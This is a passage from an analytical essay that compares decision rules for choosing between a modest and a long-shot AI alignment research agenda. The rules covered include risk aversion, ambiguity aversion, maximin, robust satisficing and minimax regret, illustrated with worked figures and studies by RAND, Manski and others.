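| 1% (no risk aversion) | x | 1% |
| 3% | x^1.31 | 2.8% |
| 10% | x² | 8.9% |

At the mean p of 1.45%, the mild caution in the second row is enough to reverse the choice. A funder who accepted the highest estimate, 10%, would still back the long shot in all three rows.

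But lowering a risk may not count as making a difference. Rethink Priorities distinguishes the view that it does from the view that a project makes a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. On the second view, the modest agenda has a 0.40% chance of making a difference, because it has an 80% chance of working and would then avert a catastrophe in one case out of 200. For the long shot, the chance is 1.45% × 40%, or 0.58%. Either project would make the same difference, one catastrophe averted, so even a very cautious funder who holds this view should prefer the long shot. The modest agenda looks safe only if the funder counts lowering the risk by half a percentage point as making a difference, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened.

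Duffy's models show how much these distinctions can matter. She compared a conservative project to reduce existential risk with a risky one that was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire, but had a higher expected value. If averting a catastrophe would make a difference for 10,000 to 100,000 years, both were 5 to roughly 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best options, animal welfare projects, whether judged by expected value or by Buchak's theory applied to the state of the world. When Duffy applied caution to the catastrophes a project itself averted or caused, even a small amount made the risky project worse than doing nothing. The conservative project remained worthwhile at low levels of caution but not at moderate ones, and a person who required a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 people would fund neither project.

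This result differs from the 0.58% and 0.40% above partly because research can backfire, and those figures assume that failed research is harmless. If a failed long shot added risk, a funder with no risk aversion would switch to the modest agenda once the harm reached 0.18 percentage points. On the same view of what counts as a difference, the person who requires 3% would switch at about 0.03 percentage points. A funder who wants to make a difference therefore has more reason to worry that a long shot could do damage than that it will achieve nothing.

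Rethink Priorities now compares several decision theories, partly because people who agree on every probability can still disagree about how to weigh gambles that don't pay off. Christiano and Matolcsi, by contrast, disagree about the probability p itself.

### A preference for the worse world

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, the wish for the world to be as good as possible. Their main example is a coin toss with these results:

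| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the world if you do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Value if you choose A | 20 | 10 |
| Value if you choose B | 10 | 20 + x |

In one example, a fair coin determines whether the world will be worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails) if nobody intervenes. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. If x is small and positive, a person who is cautious about their own difference chooses A. But A gives equal chances of a world worth 10 or 20, and B gives equal chances of a world worth 10 or 20 + x. B therefore stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cared only about the world would choose it. The funder who picks the modest agenda to be fairly sure of making a difference, despite a mean p of 1.45%, makes the same kind of choice and accepts a 49.60% risk of catastrophe instead of 49.42%.

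The preference can also lead a group to an outcome that is certain to be worse. Suppose two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both donors take the risk, exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. Each donor prefers the safe project, so together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives with no harm. Alignment funders could make the same mistake by avoiding two risky agendas that rely on opposite assumptions about neural networks, where one assumption must be right. Greaves and colleagues prove that this can't happen to people who share the same beliefs and all maximize the same expected utility. They concede that their argument from such cases is not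 conclusive, since someone could deny that benevolence rules out this kind of collective failure.

Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by being cautious about the difference they make together. A whole field that thought this way would be much more willing to fund long shots. If 100 funders each backed a different long shot with an independent 1.45% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 77%, close to the modest agenda's 80%. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at two donors, or at one field. If the group includes everyone, caution about the difference it makes starts to look like ordinary concern for the world.

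The choice of baseline is another difficulty. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, but for a funder it may mean renewing last year's grant. If the long shot already has the money, moving it to the modest agenda has an 80% chance of gaining half a point and a 1.45% chance of giving up 40 points. A cautious funder would then leave the money with the long shot. The same risk aversion therefore supports opposite choices depending on who received the last grant, even though the risk of catastrophe under each agenda hasn't changed.

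### Accountability to donors and researchers' careers

The best defence of caution about the difference one makes is that failure can have further consequences. A foundation that spends its first budget on an agenda that fails may not get a second one. Suppose its donors will provide a second budget, worth 0.4 points, only if the first project succeeds. Starting with the modest agenda is then worth 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.72 points, while starting with the long shot is worth 0.58 + 0.0145 × 0.4, or about 0.59. The modest agenda is the better start whenever the second budget is worth more than about 0.23 points.

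This reasoning is consistent with pure benevolence, because the foundation still wants only to lower the risk of catastrophe, but it is easy to exaggerate. If the donors would otherwise give their money to an equally good foundation, closing the first one would not leave the world worse off. Donors could also agree in advance to judge a long shot by the quality of its work and by whether it reports bad news early, so that failure alone would not end their support.

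Researchers have a more personal reason for caution, since few people want to give most of a career to something that fails. Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who want to make a difference are partly looking for meaning in their own lives. They doubt that this justifies the wish to make a difference in someone who hopes to find meaning through benevolence, because acting on that wish can make the world worse. However, they don't claim that such preferences are always morally wrong, and a researcher may reasonably care about things besides the good of the world. A funder can less easily justify caution on these personal grounds when the money is meant to reduce the risk to everyone.

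A funder can also make long shots less risky for the people who work on them. If researchers are likely to find out within a year whether an agenda's central idea is wrong, as Christiano expects of ARC's technical bet, those who join it risk a year of work rather than a career. Promising to fund their next project would reduce that risk further without changing p.

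## Choosing what does acceptably across the whole range

A funder can also be cautious about the probabilities themselves. The mean p of 1.45% comes from a distribution that the funder chose for lack of a better one, and at that mean the long shot leads by only 0.18 points. Several rules avoid averaging by comparing how well each plan would do at every p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

### Ellsberg's urns and the worst case

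*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice between two urns, as well as the single urn with three colours. The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you draw a red ball. Most people would rather draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it if black wins instead. They can't believe that red and black are both less than 50% likely in the second urn, so they must dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

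Ellsberg put such choices to leading decision theorists. Some, including Savage, kept their answers after seeing that those answers violated Savage's own axioms. A minority preferred the unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought these people no less reasonable.

Howard Raiffa felt the same temptation but argued against giving in to it. With the three-colour urn, most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Raiffa compared two plans that depend on a coin toss. The first bets on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The second bets on black for heads and on "red or yellow" for tails. These people should prefer the first plan, because they prefer its bet however the coin lands. Yet both plans have exactly a 50% chance of winning, whichever colour is drawn. Ellsberg replied that the coin had changed the problem.

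For the funder, the long shot resembles the urn with unknown odds. Ellsberg's rule for such cases weights the best estimate by one's confidence in it and gives the remaining weight to the worst case. If the best estimate of p is 1.45%, the long shot is worth 0.58 points on that estimate and 0.004 points in the worst case. Under the rule, it beats the modest agenda's 0.4 points only if the funder's confidence in the estimate is above about 69%.

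With no confidence at all, the rule becomes maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case. Here the worst case is the expected risk reduction at the lowest p, which is 0.004 points for the long shot and 0.4 points for the modest agenda. Moving any money from the modest agenda to the long shot lowers the worst case, so the long shot gets no funding under maximin.

The standard objection to maximin is that the most pessimistic estimate alone decides the choice. If 99 advisers put p at 10% and one put it at 0.01%, maximin would still choose the modest agenda. If that one adviser raised the estimate to 1.1%, the long shot would have a worst case of 0.44 points and get the whole budget. The arithmetic mean, by contrast, depends mostly on the most optimistic adviser.

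Mogensen and Thorstad make the same complaint about the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases and ignores everything in between. For the long shot, these cases are 0.004 and 4 points, so the long shot ranks first if the best case gets more than about 10% of the weight. If two climate policies do equally well in the extreme cases but one does much better in moderate ones, the rule ranks them equally, and a tiny advantage at the extremes would be enough to rank the wrong one higher.

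### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making covers the middle of the range as well as its ends. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it around 2000 to test plans against many simulated futures without first asking which is most likely.

In an early study, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should add subsidies for clean energy technology to a carbon tax. In economic theory, a tax alone is the most efficient policy unless markets fail in certain ways. Nobody knew how badly markets would fail in those ways over the coming decades.

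The first step was to build a model in which thousands of simulated producers choose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers differ in their tastes and tolerance for risk, and they learn about a new technology by asking others who have used it. The technology can become cheaper as more producers adopt it. The model has more than 40 parameters, and there was no good evidence about how probable many of their values were.

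The candidate strategies were a carbon tax, a subsidy, and both together, and each could adapt to changing conditions. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but fell back to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy ended once clean technologies had half the market, or after 15 years if they had not reached 20%.

The researchers then assembled an ensemble of futures by searching for combinations of parameters that reproduced the energy markets and emissions of 1995. New technologies also had to take at least 20 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market, a limit that still allowed faster growth than energy technologies had shown in the past. The search produced 1,611 plausible combinations. In the resulting futures, annual carbon emissions during the 21st century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

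Finally, they looked for the conditions under which each strategy failed. To simplify the search, they varied only the five parameters that mattered most and held the others at their averages. They measured how far economic output under each strategy fell short of output under the best one. The tax alone was best when producers were similar, learned little from each other and gained little from increasing production. The combination was best in most other cases, and the subsidy alone was never best.

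Robalino and Lempert considered probabilities only after this step. They asked how likely these market failures would have to seem to a policymaker for the combination to be preferable, and found that odds of about 1 to 2 were enough. They also searched roughly 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for counterexamples, and found a few more kinds of case that favoured the tax alone, such as those where energy costs did not affect economic growth.

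The funder can do the same on a small scale. The model is the formula 40ps + 0.4(1 − s), where s is the long shot's share of the budget. The strategies are different values of s, and the futures are different values of p. The long shot does better when p is above the break-even probability of 1%, so two advisers who disagree about p can at least agree that they need to find out whether it is above 1%. Robalino and Lempert could rule out many futures by checking them against historical data, but the funder has no comparable data to rule out a p of 10% or of 0.01%.

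The forum post *How to think about an uncertain future* urges people who fund work on the long-run future to use such methods. It says that maximizing expected value may be the right ideal, but argues that calculating it is often a poor way to make decisions, because the results look precise even when the probabilities could be wrong by orders of magnitude. It also asks how these funders would notice if their tools were misleading them, since the people they hope to help don't exist yet.

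That question is just as awkward for Robust Decision Making. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made this way. Existing studies examine how decision-makers use and view the tools. If there were good evidence about which methods work over such long periods, the uncertainty would not be so deep. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for robustness has to rest mainly on whether its principles are convincing.

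### Setting a threshold

The method usually goes with the principle of robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough across the widest range of possibilities. The funder has to decide how many points are good enough and then find the values of p at which each plan delivers at least that many.

Suppose a plan must yield at least 0.2 points. The modest agenda meets this minimum at every p, while the long shot meets it only if p is at least 0.5%. If a share s of the budget goes to the long shot and the rest to the modest agenda, the yield is smallest at the lowest p, where it is 0.4 − 0.396s points. This is at least 0.2 as long as s is no more than 50.5%, or about half the budget.

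| Points required at every p | Largest share for the long shot | Expected risk reduction with that share at the mean p of 1.45% | The same at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.40 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.45 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.49 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.54 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.004 | 100% | 0.58 points | 4 points |

Giving the long shot any share from nothing to half passes the 0.2-point test, so the funder needs another reason to choose between these shares. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing could serve as a minimum requirement, with the final choice made on other grounds. A funder who made that choice by expected value and trusted the mean of 1.45% would give the long shot half, the most the test allows. This would guarantee 0.2 points but lower the expected value by 0.09 points compared with giving the long shot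 everything.

Raising the threshold even slightly above 0.4 points, say to 0.41, moves the entire budget from the modest agenda to the long shot. No plan yields 0.41 points at every p, so the funder looks for the one that does so over the widest range. The long shot alone reaches 0.41 points whenever p is at least 1.03%, while an even split needs at least 1.05% and the modest agenda never reaches it. If the funder instead required the total risk to fall below 20%, no plan would meet the requirement at any p, because even at p = 10% the long shot lowers the risk only from 50% to 46%.

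It is hard to say where the threshold should come from. In the RAND literature, decision-makers apparently choose their own. The paper *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* notes that a shopper may easily decide when an apple is good enough, but members of an institution may struggle to agree even on which goods should count. Two members of a foundation's board, for example, might agree about every probability and still want different thresholds, one because 0.1 points seems worthwhile and the other because anything below 1 point seems too small against a risk of 50%.

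The guarantee also covers only the uncertainty the funder has included in the calculation. The table uses a fixed 0.4 points for the modest agenda, although that figure is partly a guess. If the agenda's expected risk reduction could be as low as 0.05 points, no split would guarantee 0.2.

### Whether robustness brings probabilities back in

People turn to robustness because they don't trust their probabilities, but measuring "as much of the range as possible" may itself require probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the idea to Martin Starr's 1966 domain criterion. This rule considers every possible assignment of probabilities and picks the option that is best under the largest number of them. To count them, Starr gave each assignment equal weight, which amounts to a probability distribution over probabilities.

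The long shot is best when p is between 1% and 10%, which is 90% of the range by width but only a third of it by orders of magnitude. A funder following Starr's rule would therefore choose the long shot when measuring the range by width, but the modest agenda when measuring it by orders of magnitude. The funder met the same problem when choosing a distribution to average over.

Robust satisficing happens to avoid this problem in the worked example. With a threshold of 0.2 points, the modest agenda is acceptable everywhere the long shot is and in other places too, so it covers more of the range however one measures it. The problem returns when each plan is acceptable somewhere the other fails, as with two long shots that rely on opposite assumptions about neural networks. The funder would then have to decide which plan was acceptable over the larger range.

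Savage had already raised a more general difficulty. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the possible values of p ends up with a single p, the average. If the funder measures the range in orders of magnitude and treats the result as a probability, that average is again 1.45%, and the funder might as well have maximized expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to avoid this problem. A probability distribution covers a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as the results of a die roll. But a person with imprecise probabilities need not think that exactly one member of the committee has the correct p. If the evidence is vague, the right response may be to hold the whole set. Measuring what share of the committee accepts a plan is then more like counting votes than estimating the chance that the plan is acceptable.

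They aren't sure how convincing this reply is, and it may not help the RAND researchers much, for two reasons. The researchers often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct value exists. They also usually count futures instead of probability distributions, and exactly one future will come true. The reply may not help a funder who thinks that one of four advisers is right about p much either. It works only for a funder who thinks that the evidence doesn't support any single value.

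### Why good enough might be better than best

The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for "good enough". Starr's rule also covers the whole range, but it judges each option by where it is best. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, had a practical reason for it. A shopper who takes the first ripe, unblemished apple saves the time of examining the rest. But the funder already has the full list of plans, so settling for less than the best saves no searching.

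Mogensen and Thorstad look for a better defence in the theory of voting. Starr's rule works like an ordinary election, in which each committee member votes for one favourite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which members vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In an ordinary election, similar options can split the vote. If 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version.

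The same could happen to the funder. Suppose the committee's seats are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude of p, so that two thirds of the members favour the modest agenda. If the funder lists three versions of that agenda and these members split their votes equally among them, each version gets 22% of the votes and the long shot wins with 33%. Under approval voting with a threshold of 0.2 points, all the members approve of all three versions and only 43% approve of the long shot. This is an advantage of approval voting, because a funder can always divide an agenda into several projects, and how it does so shouldn't affect which agenda gets the money.

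Approval voting has this advantage only if the threshold is fixed. RAND researchers usually call a plan acceptable if it comes close to the best plan available, so adding another option can make an acceptable plan unacceptable. They defend this standard by saying that decision-makers don't want to look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding vote-splitting matters more. They add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better, because a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be just as catastrophic if no plan could have prevented it.

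Their defence shows that approval voting is better than one alternative. They acknowledge that there are many other ways to count votes, and that some use no threshold and may be better still. A funder could, for example, ask members to compare the plans two at a time. If the members were counted by orders of magnitude, the modest agenda would beat the long shot by two to one, whatever number of points the funder considered good enough.

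### Investments that suit every scenario

People who advise governments and funders often apply the idea of robustness without doing the calculations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) is a RAND review of how to prepare for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts of when such AI will arrive range from the next few years to after 2050. The researchers, who had language models draft the review under their direction, do not endorse any of these dates.

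Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for investments that are valuable whether advanced AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some entirely different technology. Some people argue for planning for an early arrival because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues reply that this argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of precaution. They add that money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems, and that premature rules can entrench large companies or stop useful research.

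The review recommends some measures regardless of how quickly AI advances. Governments should build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. AI companies should invest in safety research and evaluation, and research funders should invest in better forecasting and better measurement of what AI can do. Other measures make sense only on particular timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near term or waiting to see how AI affects jobs.

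Even these investments don't fully pass the test. The review concedes that many would not mature in time if AI developed as fast as some company leaders expect. "Useful in every scenario" therefore means something closer to "useful in most scenarios that leave time to act". Like a slow government institute, a long-shot research agenda that needs ten years won't help if the critical period begins in three.

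Whether this standard favours modest work by definition depends on what counts as a scenario. If "the agenda succeeds" and "the agenda fails" are separate scenarios, the standard excludes every long shot, however large its payoff, because a long shot is useless in the likelier scenario. If the scenarios are instead different values of p, a long shot can pass. One with a payoff of 40 points and a p between 2% and 20% would be worth at least 0.8 points across that range, twice as much as the modest agenda.

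The long shot's share also depends on whether the test applies to each project or to the budget as a whole. If the whole budget has to be worth at least 0.2 points whatever the value of p, the long shot can have half, but it would get nothing if each project had to meet that standard in proportion to its funding.

Modest work can also fail the test. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and difficult, even when they are unlikely, as governments do with terrorist attacks. Christiano describes one such scenario, in which many existing alignment and control methods fail together. Suppose the funder adds a future in which this happens and the modest agenda removes no risk. The modest agenda's worst case is then zero, while the long shot's is still 0.004 points. Under maximin, the whole budget now goes to the long shot, and no split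 of the money can guarantee 0.2 points.

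## Minimax regret

Maximin protects against the worst case but ignores the gains a funder gives up to do so. If p turns out to be 10%, a funder who chose the modest agenda has removed 0.4 points of risk and missed the chance to remove 4. Maximin would lead to the same choice even if the missed gain were a thousand times larger. In 1951 Leonard Savage, whose theorem Bayesians rely on, proposed a rule that counts missed gains without needing probabilities.

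### Savage's rule and x-pox

An option's regret in a given state is how much less it yields than the best option in that state. If p is 10%, the modest agenda's regret is 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 points and the long shot's is zero. If p is 0.01%, the long shot's regret is 0.4 − 0.004, or about 0.4 points, and the modest agenda's is zero. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under this rule, a funder who could back only one agenda would choose the long shot.

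*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an option's largest regret as the most it falls short of the best choice in any state. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on policy choice, interprets this regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay.

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they collect. In an example from *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026), a company's headquarters sets the terms on which a manager may invest in a project that might be worthless. If headquarters cares only about its worst-case profit, it will never allow investment. If it minimizes its largest regret instead, it also counts the profit it would miss by turning down a good project.

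The economist Charles Manski has applied minimax regret to public policy for more than twenty years. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone in a community and kills anyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. A health agency that gives everybody the same treatment will save either the whole community or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half will survive.

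Suppose the agency gives treatment B to a share z of the community and treatment A to the rest. If B works, the survival rate is z instead of 1, so the regret is 1 − z. If A works, the regret is z. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when z is one half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue either for this even split or for gambling on a single treatment.

Each patient takes one treatment and lives or dies, so only the community can spread the risk. A researcher choosing an agenda to work on for ten years is in much the same position as the patient, while a funder with many grants to make is more like the agency.

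### How the rule divides a budget

Manski's general result concerns a choice between an option with a known value, A, and an uncertain option whose value lies between L and U, where L is less than A and U is greater. Suppose returns are proportional, and a share s goes to the uncertain option.

If the uncertain option turns out to be worth U, the mistake was to put 1 − s into the known option, and the regret is (1 − s)(U − A). If it turns out to be worth L, the mistake was to put s into the uncertain option, and the regret is s(A − L). Values between L and U give smaller regrets. Raising s lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when

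s = (U − A) / (U − L).

The share is always between zero and one, so the rule always divides the budget when either option might be better.

Manski illustrates the formula with a school district. Pupils there complete an average of 2.7 years of high school, and the district is considering a summer programme to prepare them for it. Nobody knows how well the programme works, so the average for pupils who take it could be anything from 0 to 4 years. The formula assigns (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5%, of pupils to the programme. A year later, 90% of them have completed their first year, so their average must be between 0.9 and 3.9 years. The district recalculates and assigns 40% of the next group. As the range narrows, the share rises to 50%, then 70%, and finally 100% when the average turns out to be 3.1 years.

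For the funder, A is 0.4 points, L is 0.004 and U is 4. The long shot's share is (4 − 0.4)/(4 − 0.004), or about 90%.

This is not a cautious choice. If p is 0.01%, the divided budget yields only 0.04 points, a tenth of what the modest agenda would have yielded. Minimax regret favours the long shot because the funder can miss out on 3.6 points by neglecting it but can lose only about 0.4 by backing it. When the uncertain option's worst value is close to zero, its share of the budget is roughly 1 − A/U. An agenda that might be up to ten times as good as the modest one gets 90% of the money, and one that might be up to twice as good gets half.

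| Range of p | Long shot's share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 20% | 95% | 0.38 points |
| 0.01% to 10% | 90% | 0.36 points |
| 0.01% to 2% | 50% | 0.20 points |
| 0.01% to 1% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.0001% to 10% | 90% | 0.36 points |

The long shot's share depends mostly on the highest credible estimate of its chance of success. Making the lowest estimate a hundred times smaller barely changes the share, because the long shot was already worth close to nothing at that estimate. If ARC learned within a year that its technical bet was in trouble, and the highest credible estimate fell from 10% to 2%, a funder following the rule would cut the bet's share from 90% to 50%.

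Minimax regret is also less sensitive than maximin to a scenario in which every choice does badly. If we add a future in which the modest agenda removes no risk, maximin moves the whole budget to the long shot, while minimax regret only raises the long shot's share from 90% to 91%. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this lower sensitivity as a main reason planners prefer to work with regret. When every choice does badly in a scenario, the differences between them are usually small, so the regrets are small too.

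### Who sets the range

The rule ignores how likely each value in the range is. If 99 advisers put p at 0.01% and one put it at 10%, the funder would still give the long shot 90% of the budget. At the average estimate of 0.11%, the divided budget would be worth about 0.08 points, a fifth of what the modest agenda offers. Maximin has the opposite fault, since it depends on the most pessimistic estimate. Minimax regret is arguably worse for a funder comparing long shots, because the optimizer's curse makes the highest estimate the least trustworthy.

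Anderson and Zachary found the same problem in British energy planning. In 2015 the operator of Britain's electricity system used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The two most extreme of its 19 scenarios alone determined the answer, 47.8 gigawatts. Changing the other 17 would have made no difference unless one became more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly general conditions, at most two scenarios determine the result when planners have a single quantity to choose. They conclude that planners who use minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

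Manski defends minimax regret on the grounds that people can agree on a range more easily than on probabilities. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, notes that a Bayesian policy requires one set of beliefs, which a divided public may not share, while minimax regret requires agreement only about which states are possible. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, adds that scientists should be honest about what they don't know if they want people to trust their claims to knowledge. He criticizes "dueling certitudes", in which researchers starting from different assumptions make contradictory predictions, each with more confidence than the evidence supports.

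This defence works best where logic or data limit the range. Nobody can complete more than four years of high school in four years, and each year's results narrow the district's range further. A probability of success is limited only to the range from 0% to 100%. With that range, the long shot's share would be (40 − 0.4)/40, or 99%. Any other agenda with a payoff of 40 points, however foolish, would get the same share if the funder compared it with the modest agenda. The funder has to rule out high values of p to get a useful answer, but Christiano and Matolcsi disagree about whether to rule them out.

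Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners set limits on the probabilities of extreme scenarios, rather than exact figures, and then minimize the largest average regret possible within those limits. Suppose p is either 0.01% or 10%, and the funder sets a maximum for the probability that it is 10%. The long shot still gets 90% of the budget if that maximum is above about 10%, and nothing if it is lower. So the funder needs only to judge whether the optimist has at least a one in ten chance of being right.

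### Adding a third agenda

Another objection, raised by the statistician Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a new agenda relies on the opposite assumption to the long shot's. It would remove 5 points of risk if p were at the bottom of its range and none if p were at the top. The funder must give the whole budget to one agenda.

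| Agenda | Yield if p is 0.01% | Yield if p is 10% | Largest regret with two agendas | Largest regret with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0.004 points | 4 points | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Modest agenda | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| New agenda | 5 points | 0 points | – | 4.0 |

With only two agendas, the long shot ranks well ahead of the modest one. Adding the new agenda puts the modest one ahead of the long shot, although neither has changed. Here the funder would choose the new agenda anyway. But if the new agenda would also add 1 point of risk at a p of 10%, its largest regret would be 5.0, and the funder would choose the modest agenda, having rejected it when the long shot was the only alternative.

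Minimax regret can also produce cycles. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which a planner who compares three options two at a time prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. They also prove that a regret-based rule can avoid depending on third options only if it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. (The proof assumes that the rule is continuous and that a larger regret never counts in an option's favour.) A funder who wants to avoid Chernoff's objection while still using regret therefore has to reintroduce probabilities.

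Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must avoid this dependence. In Manski's view, the dependence matters only if it leads to bad choices. In one sense it doesn't, because when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that one can't judge a rule by such axioms without considering the context of the decision.

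The dependence has limits too. Minimax regret satisfies a weaker axiom from the economist Jörg Stoye, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses. Under this axiom, adding an option that is never the sole best choice in any state can't change the choice among the others. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that a dominated option therefore can't act as a decoy, the way an overpriced item on a menu can make the next most expensive one look reasonable. The new agenda in the table matters because it would be the best choice if p were 0.01%, and a funder who backed the long shot in that case would miss 5 points.

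These replies are fairly convincing when the new option is real and the list is complete, but less so when organizations that want the money write the list. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best choice in even one scenario, adding a suitably designed second option can make the first the minimax regret choice. Supporters of the modest agenda could make the long shot's regret look larger by submitting a proposal that promised 5 points if the long shot failed, even with no hope of getting it funded. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best, so that one extreme proposal has less influence. An honest list can also cause trouble, because regrets depend on which agendas people have thought of, and nobody can name every agenda that might be worth funding.

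Dividing the budget removes the reversal in this example. If the new agenda's yield falls in a straight line as p rises, a funder who minimizes the largest regret gives 56% of the money to the new agenda, 44% to the long shot and nothing to the modest agenda. But Manski's guarantee that the rule will divide the budget applies only to two options. With three or more, giving everything to one can be just as good.

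### How a Bayesian would divide

In an earlier version of the x-pox example, Manski supposes that everyone agrees treatment B has a 70% chance of being the one that works. A Bayesian who values each survivor equally gives B to the whole community, accepting a 30% chance that everybody dies. A Bayesian who values the logarithm of the survival rate, so that each additional survivor counts for less, gives B to 70% and A to 30%. Minimax regret does not use the 70% figure, and under either valuation half the community gets each treatment.

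The funder can make the same comparison. Suppose p is 10% with probability 14.4% and 0.01% otherwise, which gives the same mean of 1.45% as the log-uniform distribution. Applying Manski's formulas to the two agendas gives these shares for the long shot:

| How the funder values the points removed | Bayesian | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Every point counts equally | 100% | 90% |
| By their logarithm | 5% | 48% |

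A Bayesian divides the budget only because returns diminish. On a logarithmic scale, falling from 0.4 points to 0.04 is as bad as rising from 0.4 to 4 is good, and the fall is much more likely here. If the probability that p is 10% rose to one half, the Bayesian would raise the long shot's share of the budget from 5% to 45%, while the minimax regret share would stay at 48%.

A funder who cares only whether a catastrophe happens has no reason to use the logarithm. A Bayesian has a better reason to divide the budget if each extra dollar given to an agenda achieves less. A funder who uses minimax regret divides it even without either reason, because they don't know which agenda is better, and stops dividing it once the range for p lies entirely on one side of 1%.

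A Bayesian can use regret too. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) consider a trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, where doing nothing is worth exactly zero. Following the usual rule, which minimizes average regret, means treating everybody, but it would mean treating nobody if one success had been a failure. They propose squaring each regret before averaging, so that large mistakes count much more than small ones. Following one version of their rule means treating 54% of people after the original trial and 46% after the altered one.

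With the probabilities above, a Bayesian funder who minimized the average squared regret would give the long shot 93% of the budget, because missing 3.6 points would count about 80 times as much as losing 0.4. Squaring regrets and taking logarithms are both ways of being cautious about large losses, but squaring puts more weight on missing a breakthrough. Taking logarithms gives the long shot almost nothing here because it puts more weight on ending up with very little.

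### Fixing the compute for safety research in advance

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret directly to AI safety. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan assumes that with starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way. Both forecasts come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

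A regulator can move computing power into safety research, within limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of AI development may be delayed by more than a year. The regulator has to set the three shares before learning how well safety research works.

Gan considers 13 possibilities for how it works. One is the baseline, and nine others each change one feature of it. Safety research may be a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive as in the baseline, or become more productive as AI improves. What researchers learn may protect less well against stronger models. Progress may depend on the amount of computing power used as well as the share. Safety work may also advance capabilities, and danger may continue after the 18 months, at a low or a high level. The last three combine several changes.

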